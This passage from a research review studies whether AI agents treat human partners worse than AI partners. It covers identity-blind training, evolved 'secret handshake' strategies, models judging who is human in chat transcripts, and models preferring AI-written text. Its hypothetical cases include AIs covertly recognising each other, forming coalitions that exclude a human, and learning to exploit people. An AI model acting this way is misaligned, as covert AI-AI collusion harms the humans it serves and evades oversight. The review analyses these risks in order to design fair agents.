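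The noise also had to differ between the agents. When both received identical readings, they ended up always defecting. When their readings differed but their noise levels were the same, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a program that always defected. Baker had suspected that agents learn to respond to a partner when the partner may know something they don't, and these results fit that.

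A designer could combine this method with an identity-blind reward. In any one game, an agent may put more weight on one partner's payoff than on another's. As long as the weights are drawn without regard to the partner's type, a human's payoff is as likely as an AI's to receive a large weight.

Baker's experiment with three agents suggests a way to let agents remember individuals without revealing their type. Two agents played at a time while the third watched. Each agent had a list of 16 random numbers that the others could see, and the lists changed with every game. An agent that had only watched a player later defected more against it if it always defected than if it always cooperated, so the watcher had learned something about the player's reputation. The lists served as temporary names that contained no information about type and couldn't carry a reputation into the next game, although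 an agent's behaviour under such a name can still reveal its type.

The same training also led agents to exclude others. In a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, two often formed a coalition and kept the third away from the food. With high noise in training, a single agent suffered as many as 90% of the deaths in a game. The agents had no labels indicating whom to exclude. If the three had been two AIs and a human, blind observations and rewards would not by themselves have prevented the AIs from excluding the human.

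### Secret handshakes

Agents can also learn to recognise their own kind, for example through a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that strategies of the same kind use to identify each other. Handshakes could let AI agents favour one another even if the designer doesn't label which partners are AI.

The idea comes from evolutionary game theory. Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) considers a population stuck in an inefficient but stable pattern, such as everyone defecting. A mutant appears that can send a signal without lowering its payoff and see whether its opponent sends it too. The mutant defects against opponents that don't signal and cooperates with those that do. In the donation game, it earns 0 against non-mutants, the same as they earn against each other, and 2 against other mutants. The mutants therefore do better on average and spread.

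Robson concludes that the improvement can only be temporary in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a later mutant can send the signal and then defect, earning 4 from every cooperator it meets. In the repeated game, cooperators can punish such impostors, and Robson argues that cooperation seems certain to evolve eventually. In *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya assume that sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff. They reach the more modest result that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

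Robson's signal is separate from the moves of the game, so a designer who controls what the agents observe could remove it. A handshake made of ordinary moves is harder to remove. Knight, Harper and colleagues found that such handshakes can evolve without anyone programming them (*Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, 2017).

### Competing to take over a population

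Knight and colleagues compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma using a Moran process, a model of evolution in a population of fixed size. Every player plays a match against every other. The process then picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. These steps repeat until only one strategy remains. A strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it is the one that remains.

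Suppose a population of *N* players contains *i* copies of one strategy, and the rest play another. Let *f*ᵢ be the average payoff of the first strategy at that point and *g*ᵢ the average payoff of the second. If the payoffs from each pairing are fixed, the first strategy takes over with probability

*x*ᵢ = (1 + Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ⁻¹ Πₖ₌₁ʲ *g*ₖ/*f*ₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ₌₁ᴺ⁻¹ Πₖ₌₁ʲ *g*ₖ/*f*ₖ)

A strategy with no advantage takes over with probability *i*/*N*. To see what a handshake is worth, take four players and add 2 to all the payoffs in the donation game so that none are negative. Ignoring the opening moves, players with a handshake earn 4 a round from each other and 2 from defectors, while defectors earn 2 from everyone. A single handshaker takes over a population of three defectors with probability 1/(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.45), or 31%, compared with 25% for a strategy with no advantage. Three handshakers eliminate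 a single defector with probability 86%, compared with 75%. (Knight and colleagues relied on simulations, because the formula is inaccurate for strategies that make random choices.)

Three of the 164 strategies, called TF1, TF2 and TF3, were finite-state automata that Knight and colleagues had evolved for this contest. A finite-state automaton switches between a few internal states depending on the opponent's moves, and makes a fixed move with each transition. The evolutionary algorithm scored each candidate by its average probability of taking over a population when it started as half of that population. The opponents came from a set of 150 other strategies.

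TF1 opens with a handshake, cooperating twice and then defecting (written CCD). If its opponent opens the same way, TF1 cooperates from then on, unless the opponent later defects. If the opponent opens differently, TF1 nearly always defects. Only one other strategy in the study got TF1 to cooperate, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 opens with CD, plays CDD against its own copies and then cooperates with them. It defects against almost all other strategies. TF3 has no handshake. It cooperates with any strategy that cooperates and tolerates a few defections before it defects for the rest of the match.

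The table gives their ranks in populations of 14. Invasion means starting as a single player and taking over the population, and resistance means surviving when a single outsider appears. Collective Strategy is a human design with a CD handshake, and Evolved FSM 16 is an automaton that evolved to maximise its average payoff in tournaments.

| Strategy | Selected for | Handshake | Rank at invasion | Rank at resistance |
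|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Designed by hand | CD | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | Takeover, no noise | CCD | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | Takeover, no noise | CD, then D with its own kind | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | Takeover, 1% noise | None | 16 | 13 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | Total payoff | None apparent | 1 | Below 16 |

Established populations of handshakers were very hard to displace. TF1 survived a single invader 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a strategy with no advantage. A lone invader gets nothing from a handshake because it has no copies to recognise, so it must earn high payoffs from strangers. Starting from a single player, Evolved FSM 16 took over the population 21% of the time, about three times the 7.1% expected without an advantage. The best invaders in larger populations were generally cooperative strategies that never defected first.

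A handshake must include at least one defection to distinguish a strategy's copies from ordinary cooperators. The defection is risky because some opponents retaliate severely. Defecting in the first round is especially risky, which may be why TF1 and TF2 both open with cooperation.

People who didn't know the code would fare badly against TF1. Someone playing tit-for-tat would cooperate in the first three rounds, because TF1 cooperates in the first two. But TF1 defects in the third, so it would treat this reciprocal player as an outsider. If the AIs in a population shared such a code and humans didn't, the AIs would cooperate much less with humans than with each other, even with no labels showing who was human.

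### What handshakes suggest about blind rewards

Knight and colleagues conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes. The strategies evolved to maximise total payoff did not appear to have handshakes, but two of the three evolved for takeover did.

The takeover score depends on who earns each point. A strategy's chance of taking over rises when a copy of it earns a point and falls when an outsider does. This gives the strategy an obvious reason to find out who its partner is. A reward based only on what happens in the game removes that reason, which is some evidence in favour of identity-blind rewards.

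A blind reward can still leave an agent with reasons to work out what kind of partner it has. An agent that maximises its own payoff can gain by probing its partners if some of them are exploitable. Developers may also unintentionally bring back something like the takeover score. If they test candidate agents mostly against copies of the same candidates, then keep and copy the winners, an agent that cooperates only with its own kind could do well even though every reward was blind.

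The evidence that noise prevents handshakes is weaker. TF3 evolved with 1% noise and had no handshake, but it also evolved in a smaller population than the other two and had 8 internal states instead of 16. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain why it had no handshake. Noise does make handshakes less reliable. If each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, two copies of TF1 complete their three opening rounds without an error only 94% of the time (0.99⁶). But Knight and colleagues note that handshakes can be designed to correct errors and work well in noisy conditions, so adding noise would not be a dependable defence.

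Three automata are too few to estimate how often handshakes evolve. Knight and colleagues found another handshake when they tried to evolve something like Collective Strategy. The evolved strategy opened with DC, then played tit-for-tat with opponents that gave the right response and defected against the rest. Handshakes are therefore unlikely to be a fluke of two runs, but nobody knows how common they would be among neural networks trained on ordinary payoffs. The agents of Weis and colleagues played half their games with other learners and came to treat them differently from most fixed strategies. It is unclear whether they used anything like a handshake to do so.

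### The missing test with people

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with the human or AI label hidden and then measured how it treats real people and AIs. *Playing Against the Machine* and *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* compare how people behave with different partners or labels, and neither trained an agent for the purpose. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) comes closer because it trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulation and then had people play 100 rounds against each of three agents. But it compares the agents with one another and doesn't test whether they treat humans and AIs differently.

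The nearest evidence comes from S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used for their bots. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) paired S++ with people and with copies of itself in four repeated games of at least 50 rounds. S++ doesn't need information about who its partner is. It starts with a set of strategies computed from the rules of the game and learns during play which works. It learned to cooperate with its copies, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds.

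This looks like the problem identity-blind training is meant to solve, even though the algorithm had no label. But the figure counts rounds in which both players cooperated, so it doesn't show how often S++ itself did. People also failed to cooperate consistently with each other in these games, so they probably caused at least part of the shortfall.

Crandall and colleagues then let the algorithm send and respond to simple messages, and called the new version S#. In their final study, 66 people played three games through an interface that hid whether their partner was human. Being able to exchange messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a human player. The lack of communication may therefore have been a larger obstacle to cooperation than whether the partner was human.

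In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) investigated why S# often failed to establish cooperation with people when it could not communicate. In their game, two players took turns picking coloured blocks of different values, three each per round, and lost money if their blocks did not form a valid set. The players could cooperate safely by each collecting a set of moderate value every round. They could earn more by alternating who collected the most valuable set, but each player then had to trust the other to give up that set in the next round.

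None of the ten human pairs who could not communicate took turns in this way, and most settled on the safe arrangement. Pairs of S# robots often learned to take turns even without communication, and they almost never chose the safe arrangement. S# starts with a high aspiration level, so it tries the riskier and more profitable options first. When a robot played a person without communication, they often failed to cooperate at all.

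Whiting and colleagues attribute this partly to how differently people and the algorithm handle risk. If they are right, hiding the partner's type would not help, because robots that apply the same rule to everyone could still cooperate less successfully with humans. Similarly, agents that train mostly with other AIs could settle on conventions that suit AIs but that people find too risky or don't recognise.

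A direct test would need two groups of agents trained on the same mix of humans and AIs, one with the label and one without. The main practical obstacle is how much play training requires. The PPI agents of Weis and colleagues played 20,000 games in each of 30 phases, or 60 million rounds in total. People replacing the fixed strategies would have had to play about 30 million of those rounds.

A designer would therefore probably train agents mostly with simulated people built from records of real play. But the AI hardly ever defected first in the chat games of *Playing Against the Machine*, so records like these contain almost no information about how people respond to repeated exploitation. A simulated person built from them might keep cooperating where a real one would retaliate, and an agent trained with it could learn that humans are safe to exploit.

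## Language models: recognising humans, and favouring AI text without labels

A language model has learned from text by both humans and AIs, so it may be able to recognise a human from a chat. It might also treat humans differently without recognising them, because it prefers the way AIs write.

### Picking the human out of two conversations

In the inverted Turing test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996, a machine judges who is human. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave judges 557 pairs of written dialogues, each between a human interrogator and a witness. One witness in each pair was human and the other was an AI, and the judge had to pick the human.

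The dialogues come from an ordinary Turing test, which Jones and Bergen (2025) describe in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators chatted with a human witness and an AI witness side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The AI witnesses were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The three language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human.

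| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 48.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9% |

The human figure is for the original interrogators, who could ask their own questions. Opus 4.6 only read the transcripts afterwards, but did much better. GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language-model text, without interpreting the conversation.

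More reasoning made little difference. Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% with no reasoning and 77.9% with the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%.

Much smaller models can learn the task too. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small, older language model, on labelled dialogues, and it reached 78.5%, about the same as Opus 4.6 without such training. A classifier based only on which words the witness used scored 47.0%, so the difference isn't only in vocabulary. An agent in training gets rewards instead of labels, which makes the patterns harder to learn, but it wouldn't need to be a frontier model to learn them.

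### Human-like personas and longer chats

About half the AI witnesses played a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who leaves out full stops and apostrophes and usually answers in fewer than five words. When the AI had no persona, Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 95.8% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 93.4%. With the persona, their accuracy fell to 59.0% and 57.6%. Human interrogators' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%, meaning they mistook the AI with the persona for the human in about three of five pairs.

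The persona made little difference to GPTZero. It did worst on ELIZA, where it was right only 59.0% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were always right. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

For identity-blind training, the results without a persona are probably more relevant, since a program that books delivery slots, for example, has no obvious reason to adopt one. Opus 4.6 was right in about 95% of these pairs and GPT-5.5 in about 92%, excluding pairs with ELIZA. The AIs without a persona were still trying to pass as human, so an AI that writes in its usual style should be even easier to recognise.

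The interrogators, however, were trying to expose the AI, which an ordinary business partner would not do. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, and that interrogators did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A chat about delivery slots would contain few such tests unless the agent had learned to run them.

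Longer dialogues were not consistently easier to judge. When Hager and colleagues grouped the dialogues by length, accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% for Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 100% for GPTZero, with no steady rise. This is compatible with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the best possible guess gets more accurate with every round, because that calculation follows one partner for longer, while the benchmark compares different conversations. Interrogators could stop early once they were sure, so the short dialogues may include many of the easiest cases. The groups also contained different mixtures of AI witnesses, and there were few very long dialogues.

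### How recognition has improved

Two years earlier, language models performed poorly at this. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge transcripts from an earlier Turing test, each in isolation. Half had human witnesses and half had AIs. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 judged real humans to be human only 34.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the most convincing AI witness. Its accuracy rose to 58% on a smaller set of 50 transcripts, which it saw in sequence with its own earlier verdicts but no feedback.

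A judge that scores well below 50% can still tell the groups apart to some extent. If GPT-4 had reversed all its verdicts, it would have been right 63.6% of the time. It called AIs "human" about 27 percentage points more often than it called humans "human". An agent that learns from reward doesn't need to label the groups correctly. If the partners it would call "AI" turn out to be easy to exploit, it can learn to exploit them, even though most of them are people.

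Models can also fail to use cues that are in plain sight. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous group chats, four to a room, for three minutes at a time. Afterwards everyone had to say who was human, including the AIs. People scored 72% and the AIs 47%, mostly because the AIs took too many of each other for humans. (The paper describes its scoring inconsistently, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.)

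People's messages in these chats averaged 5.3 words, and the AIs' messages were more than three times as long. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The chats therefore gave plenty of clues about who was human, but the AIs inferred little from them. The AIs ran on small open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about frontier models.

Even one message can be enough for a useful guess. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared 998 messages that people had sent to an AI with the messages GPT-5 wrote when asked for the most likely message in place of each one. A language model scored both versions for how much they resembled a real user's message. The human message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%, and the rest were ties.

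Models newer than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are now in use, but there seem to be no published results for them on the 557 pairs. Newer and larger models generally did better, so today's models may well do better still. They will also have to judge newer AI partners, which could be harder to recognise. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges came out after the AIs they were judging, and so may have been trained on text by those AIs.

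Some evidence suggests that such familiarity matters. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models which model family, such as GPT or Llama, had written a given response. The models answered correctly 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about later ones. An agent's ability to recognise AIs could therefore decline after deployment, as newer models replace familiar ones.

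### Judging one partner instead of two

Picking the human from a pair of dialogues is easier than judging one dialogue alone, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human and only has to decide which seems more human. Suppose a judge gives a human a score of 45 out of 100 for seeming human, and an AI a score of 30. The judge will get the pair right, but if it sees the dialogues separately and labels anyone scoring below 50 an AI, it will mistake the human for an AI.

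GPTZero's accuracy fell from 89.4% on pairs to 77.4% on single dialogues. Hager and colleagues report no such figure for the language models, but a standard result from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate. If the scores of humans and AIs follow two normal distributions of equal width, a judge who is right in a proportion *p* of pairs can be right in a proportion

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √2)

of single dialogues, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 81% for GPTZero, slightly more than it achieved. It gives 71% for Opus 4.6 and 69% for GPT-5.5.

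These accuracies convert into cooperation gaps in the same way as for moves in a game. If half of an agent's partners are human and it cooperates only with those that GPTZero calls AIs, its cooperation gap is

2 × 0.774 − 1 = 0.548

or about 55 percentage points. That is close to the 52 points implied by the guesses of the people who made advertisements with a hidden AI partner. At 71% accuracy, the gap would be about 41 points. A better judge could support a larger gap, up to the total variation distance between the two kinds of dialogue.

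### Recognition that nobody asked for

In all these tests, the models were told to work out who was human. An agent negotiating a price has no such instruction, and no published experiment appears to show a language model working out unprompted that its partner is human and then cooperating less.

The closest evidence concerns how models react to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions as they read, which is low when a model is confident about the next word. Five models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more confident when reading its own answers than any other model's.

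This difference was essentially absent in the smallest models tested, with about 2 billion parameters, and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In another model, the difference first appeared with training on example conversations and grew with later reinforcement learning.

A model can react this way without any belief about who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal for how surprising the latest word is. A model's own words are rarely surprising to it, so it stays confident. Their results show that a model can respond to authorship without being asked about it. They mainly compared a model's own text with text by other models, so the results don't show how a model would react to a human partner.

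Models do badly when asked whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of each set. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged only 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones.

The models did no better when they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, and were right about as often as random guessing would be. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though such models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, they often associated good writing with these two families.

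Earlier studies disagree about whether models can recognise their own outputs. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do this, while Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability. The models they tested instead chose the answer that seemed best.

What a model says about authorship may also be a poor guide to how it reacts. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 almost never claimed a text as its own. One explanation it gave was that claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea, so it may have been cautious rather than unable to tell. G. and Lindsey found that models could report when someone else had written the start of their reply, but through a different mechanism from the one behind the automatic effect on confidence. An auditor who asks an agent whether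 its partner is human could therefore miss a difference in how the agent responds to humans.

Models use a partner's identity when they know it. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, a model wrote explanations to help another model solve maths problems. Telling the first model which model it was helping improved weaker solvers' accuracy by up to 10%. Because the prompt supplied the identity, it remains unclear how often a model would infer it and adapt.

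### A preference for descriptions by AIs

Humans may lose out even when a language model doesn't recognise them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between pairs of items, such as two products for sale. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, but a human had written one and a language model the other. The prompt did not identify the writer of either description.

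The researchers used 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers with their abstracts, and 250 films with plot summaries. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of facts, and each model then wrote its own description from the list. For the papers, the models read the full text without the abstract and had to write a new one of about the same length. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order.

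Models might choose AI descriptions because those descriptions are better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to choose between the same kinds of pairs, also without knowing who had written what. They counted as bias only the amount by which the models chose AI text more often than people did. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's version.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
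|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. The difference was largest for products, where people preferred the human descriptions and the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, there was essentially no difference.

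The film results are also the hardest to interpret. The models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the two versions may have mentioned different parts of the plot. A model that chose the AI's summary could have been responding to the plot details rather than the style.

Some of the models also tended to choose whichever item came first, which can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the AI's text in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it would choose the AI's text only 58% of the time.

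### No detectable preference for a model's own text

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so their preference for AI text could have been a preference for their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the experiment, and found that the models chose AI descriptions of products 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did, depending on which model wrote the text and which one chose.

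To isolate any preference for a model's own text, he fitted the equation

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is how often model *j* chose model *i*'s text over a human's, and μ is the baseline. *a*ᵢ accounts for some models writing more appealing text, and *b*ⱼ accounts for some models choosing AI text more often in general. The own-model premium, γ, applies only when a model judges its own text, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder.

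For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Żatuchin then recalculated the difference for all 120 possible ways of assigning which model counted as each writer's "own". Twenty-nine of these gave a difference at least as large, so the observed one could easily be due to chance. Across products, papers and films, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

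This is fairly good evidence against a large premium, because the test would have detected a 5-point premium 97% of the time, but it can't rule out a smaller one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in the question. However, the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

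Żatuchin did find an own-model premium of about 15 points when he applied the same method to results by Tan and colleagues. Their models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. But a model-written passage tends to repeat the model's existing beliefs, so the models may have favoured agreement rather than their own style. In another study he cites, eight of 20 models preferred their own text and nine preferred other text.

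A shared preference for AI text would be worse for humans than each model favouring only its own writing. A human seller competing with an AI seller would be at a disadvantage with nearly every AI buyer, instead of only with buyers that are the same model as the AI seller.

### Why models might prefer AI text

AI text may be better in some ways. People preferred GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, so some of the models' preference for them is probably reasonable. Quality is a less plausible explanation for the models' preference for AI product descriptions, because people preferred the human ones. However, only six people judged each type of item. They were research assistants, not real customers, and unlike the models, they could say they had no preference.

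*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a language model favoured AI text when people did not. People and the model rated stories without any information about who had written them. The model strongly favoured the AI stories, giving all of them perfect scores on several measures, including originality.

Models may also favour AI text because its style is familiar. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) had models choose between human and AI summaries. They preferred the AI summaries, and more strongly when these shared less wording with the human ones. They also preferred summaries by smaller models, and quality is unlikely to explain that choice. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

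Żatuchin's analysis found that models did not prefer their own text to other AI text. If they favoured AI text only because it is predictable, they should like their own best, since G. and Lindsey found that models are most confident when reading their own text. Perhaps all AI text is so similar in style that the extra familiarity of a model's own text makes no difference. The conflict may also not be real, because the two studies used mostly different models.

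The third explanation is that models recognise AI text and favour it for that reason. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) provides some evidence against this. The study used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. People and 13 language models then chose the version that better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

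| Label on GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| "AI-generated" | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| "Human-written" | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The label on Queneau's version was always the opposite of the one on GPT-4's. The models marked text down when they believed an AI had written it, much more than people did. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's text almost exactly half the time. If they had recognised it and reacted in the same way, they would have chosen it less often. These results also show that models don't always favour AI text, at least when the alternative is by a celebrated author.

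Labels have the opposite effect in some other tasks. In the conformity experiments described earlier, models followed a consensus of AIs more readily than a human one. Models might treat AIs as poor at writing fiction but good at calculation, so the Queneau results may not predict how models choose between product descriptions.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo also give reason to doubt that recognition explains the preference. For the papers, Laurito and colleagues tested the same version that got only 39.9% of pairs right in the inverted Turing test, and it preferred AI text even though it could not identify AIs correctly. It may have mistaken AI text for human text and favoured it for that reason, which would fit the results from Queneau, but nobody seems to have tested this.

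The preference could also come from familiar social prejudices. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human text sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that models may rate such text lower. AI text usually lacks these signs. In that case, the bias would mainly affect particular groups, and an average across all humans would understate its effect on them.

I think familiar style is the best-supported explanation, and that quality contributes in some cases. Neither explanation requires the model to recognise who wrote the text.

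### Losing out without being recognised

An agent can therefore disadvantage humans without any belief about which partners are human. AI partners tend to write in a style that influences the agent's choice, but the agent need not value that style as a sign of an AI. Removing labels would not prevent this, because these experiments had none.

An identity-blind reward might not correct the preference either. Suppose a buying agent is rewarded for the quality of what it buys. If two sellers offer the same product, the agent earns the same reward whichever it chooses, so training doesn't discourage it from favouring the seller whose description an AI wrote. Training would discourage the preference only when it led the agent to buy something worse.

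These experiments measured which item a model chose, not whether it cooperated with the seller. A bias in choosing partners could still have a large effect on them without changing the cooperation gap. Suppose an agent chooses between one human and one AI partner for ten rounds of the donation game, and the agent and its chosen partner always cooperate. The chosen partner earns 20 and the other earns nothing. If the agent chooses the AI 89% of the time, the rate at which models chose items described by GPT-4, the AI earns an average of 17.8 and the human 2.2. The cooperation gap is zero, because the agent cooperates fully with every partner it plays.

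## Removing the cues and checking that conduct is equal

A designer who wants an agent to treat humans and AIs equally can mask the features that distinguish them, erase traces of the partner's type from the agent's internal state, penalise unequal conduct during training, or train the agent with the partner's type as an input and average over the possible types in use. The last three methods usually need a record of which partners are human during training, but not afterwards. Masking never needs one.

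### Masking the channel

Timing is the easiest cue to mask. A relay between the two parties can hold each reply and deliver it exactly one minute after the previous message, whoever wrote it. Response time then carries no information, as long as every reply is ready within the minute. But suppose 5% of human replies take longer and no AI replies do. After 20 replies, 64% of humans will have been late at least once, which reveals that they are human. A longer delay would make late replies rarer, but it would also slow every conversation.

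The relay can also limit partners to a menu of fixed messages. This removes differences in spelling, wording and length, but partners still choose which message to send. In the chat games of *Playing Against the Machine*, about 80% of the AI's statements set out an explicit rule for the game, compared with 3% of people's. Including a message such as "I will copy your last move" in the menu would preserve that difference, but leaving it out would remove a useful way to agree on terms.

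If partners need free text, a program can rewrite it in a neutral style. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, tested how well neutral rewriting hides gender in German résumés. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, ten for each combination of male or female and German or Turkish. Each language model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for every pair. Every profile appeared with every name, so any systematic difference between men's and women's résumés had to come from the model's response to the name.

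Leininger and colleagues then deleted the names and personal details and used rules to neutralise gendered job titles. For example, *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*. They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender or ethnicity of the deleted name from the remaining words, and tested it on new profiles. Random guessing would be right half the time.

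| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The most reliable clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to call men *Fachmann* instead. The rule merged *Fachmann* with its female form, *Fachfrau*, but did not change *Fachkraft*, so it hid the gendered ending but not the choice between *Fachkraft* and the gendered words. A designer could add *Fachkraft* to the rule, but would have to discover the problem first.

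An accuracy of 87.7% would allow a gap of about 75 percentage points in how a system treats the two groups. Leininger and colleagues stress that this doesn't show any real hiring system would discriminate. The masking also seems to have worked for ethnicity, at least against a classifier that uses only word frequencies.

The gender result matters for designers who plan to use a language model to rewrite partners' messages. A rewriter that receives only the message can't add information about the partner's type, but it can turn many faint cues into one obvious one, such as a frequently repeated word. A rewriter that also receives the account name can add information, as these models did.

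Deleting obvious cues may also leave most of a bias in place. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained two language models to identify people's occupations from online biographies. Deleting names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." hardly changed the models' accuracy, but it narrowed the typical gap between their success rates for women and men only from 13.6 to 12.3 percentage points in one model and from 13.4 to 10.7 in the other.

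Masking text and timing leaves the partner's moves visible. In the earlier example, those moves allowed a cooperation gap of up to 93 points by round 100.

### Training against an adversary

Instead of cleaning the input, a designer can try to train the agent so that its internal state contains no trace of the partner's type. The usual method adds a second network, called the adversary, which tries to guess the type from the agent's internal state. The adversary trains to reduce its own error, *L*ₐ, while the agent trains to minimise

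*L*ₜ − λ *L*ₐ

Here *L*ₜ measures how badly the agent does its task (for an agent trained on reward, the negative of its expected reward), and λ is the weight on hiding the partner's type. The agent gains when the adversary guesses badly. If the agent's internal state were independent of the partner's type, and it chose its moves from that state alone, it would cooperate at the same rate with humans and AIs.

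However, an adversary can fail to detect information that is still there. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to predict either the sentiment of a Twitter post or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal state, and by the end of training it did about as well as chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same design and data as the adversary. The table shows how often the attacker was correct.

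| Task | Hidden attribute | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. In the sentiment task, the adversary had scored 49.0%, which would have suggested that none of the information remained. The attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on posts not used in the adversarial training.

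Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its task. Setting λ to 5 also left the network guessing the sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to make text classifiers blind to an attribute.

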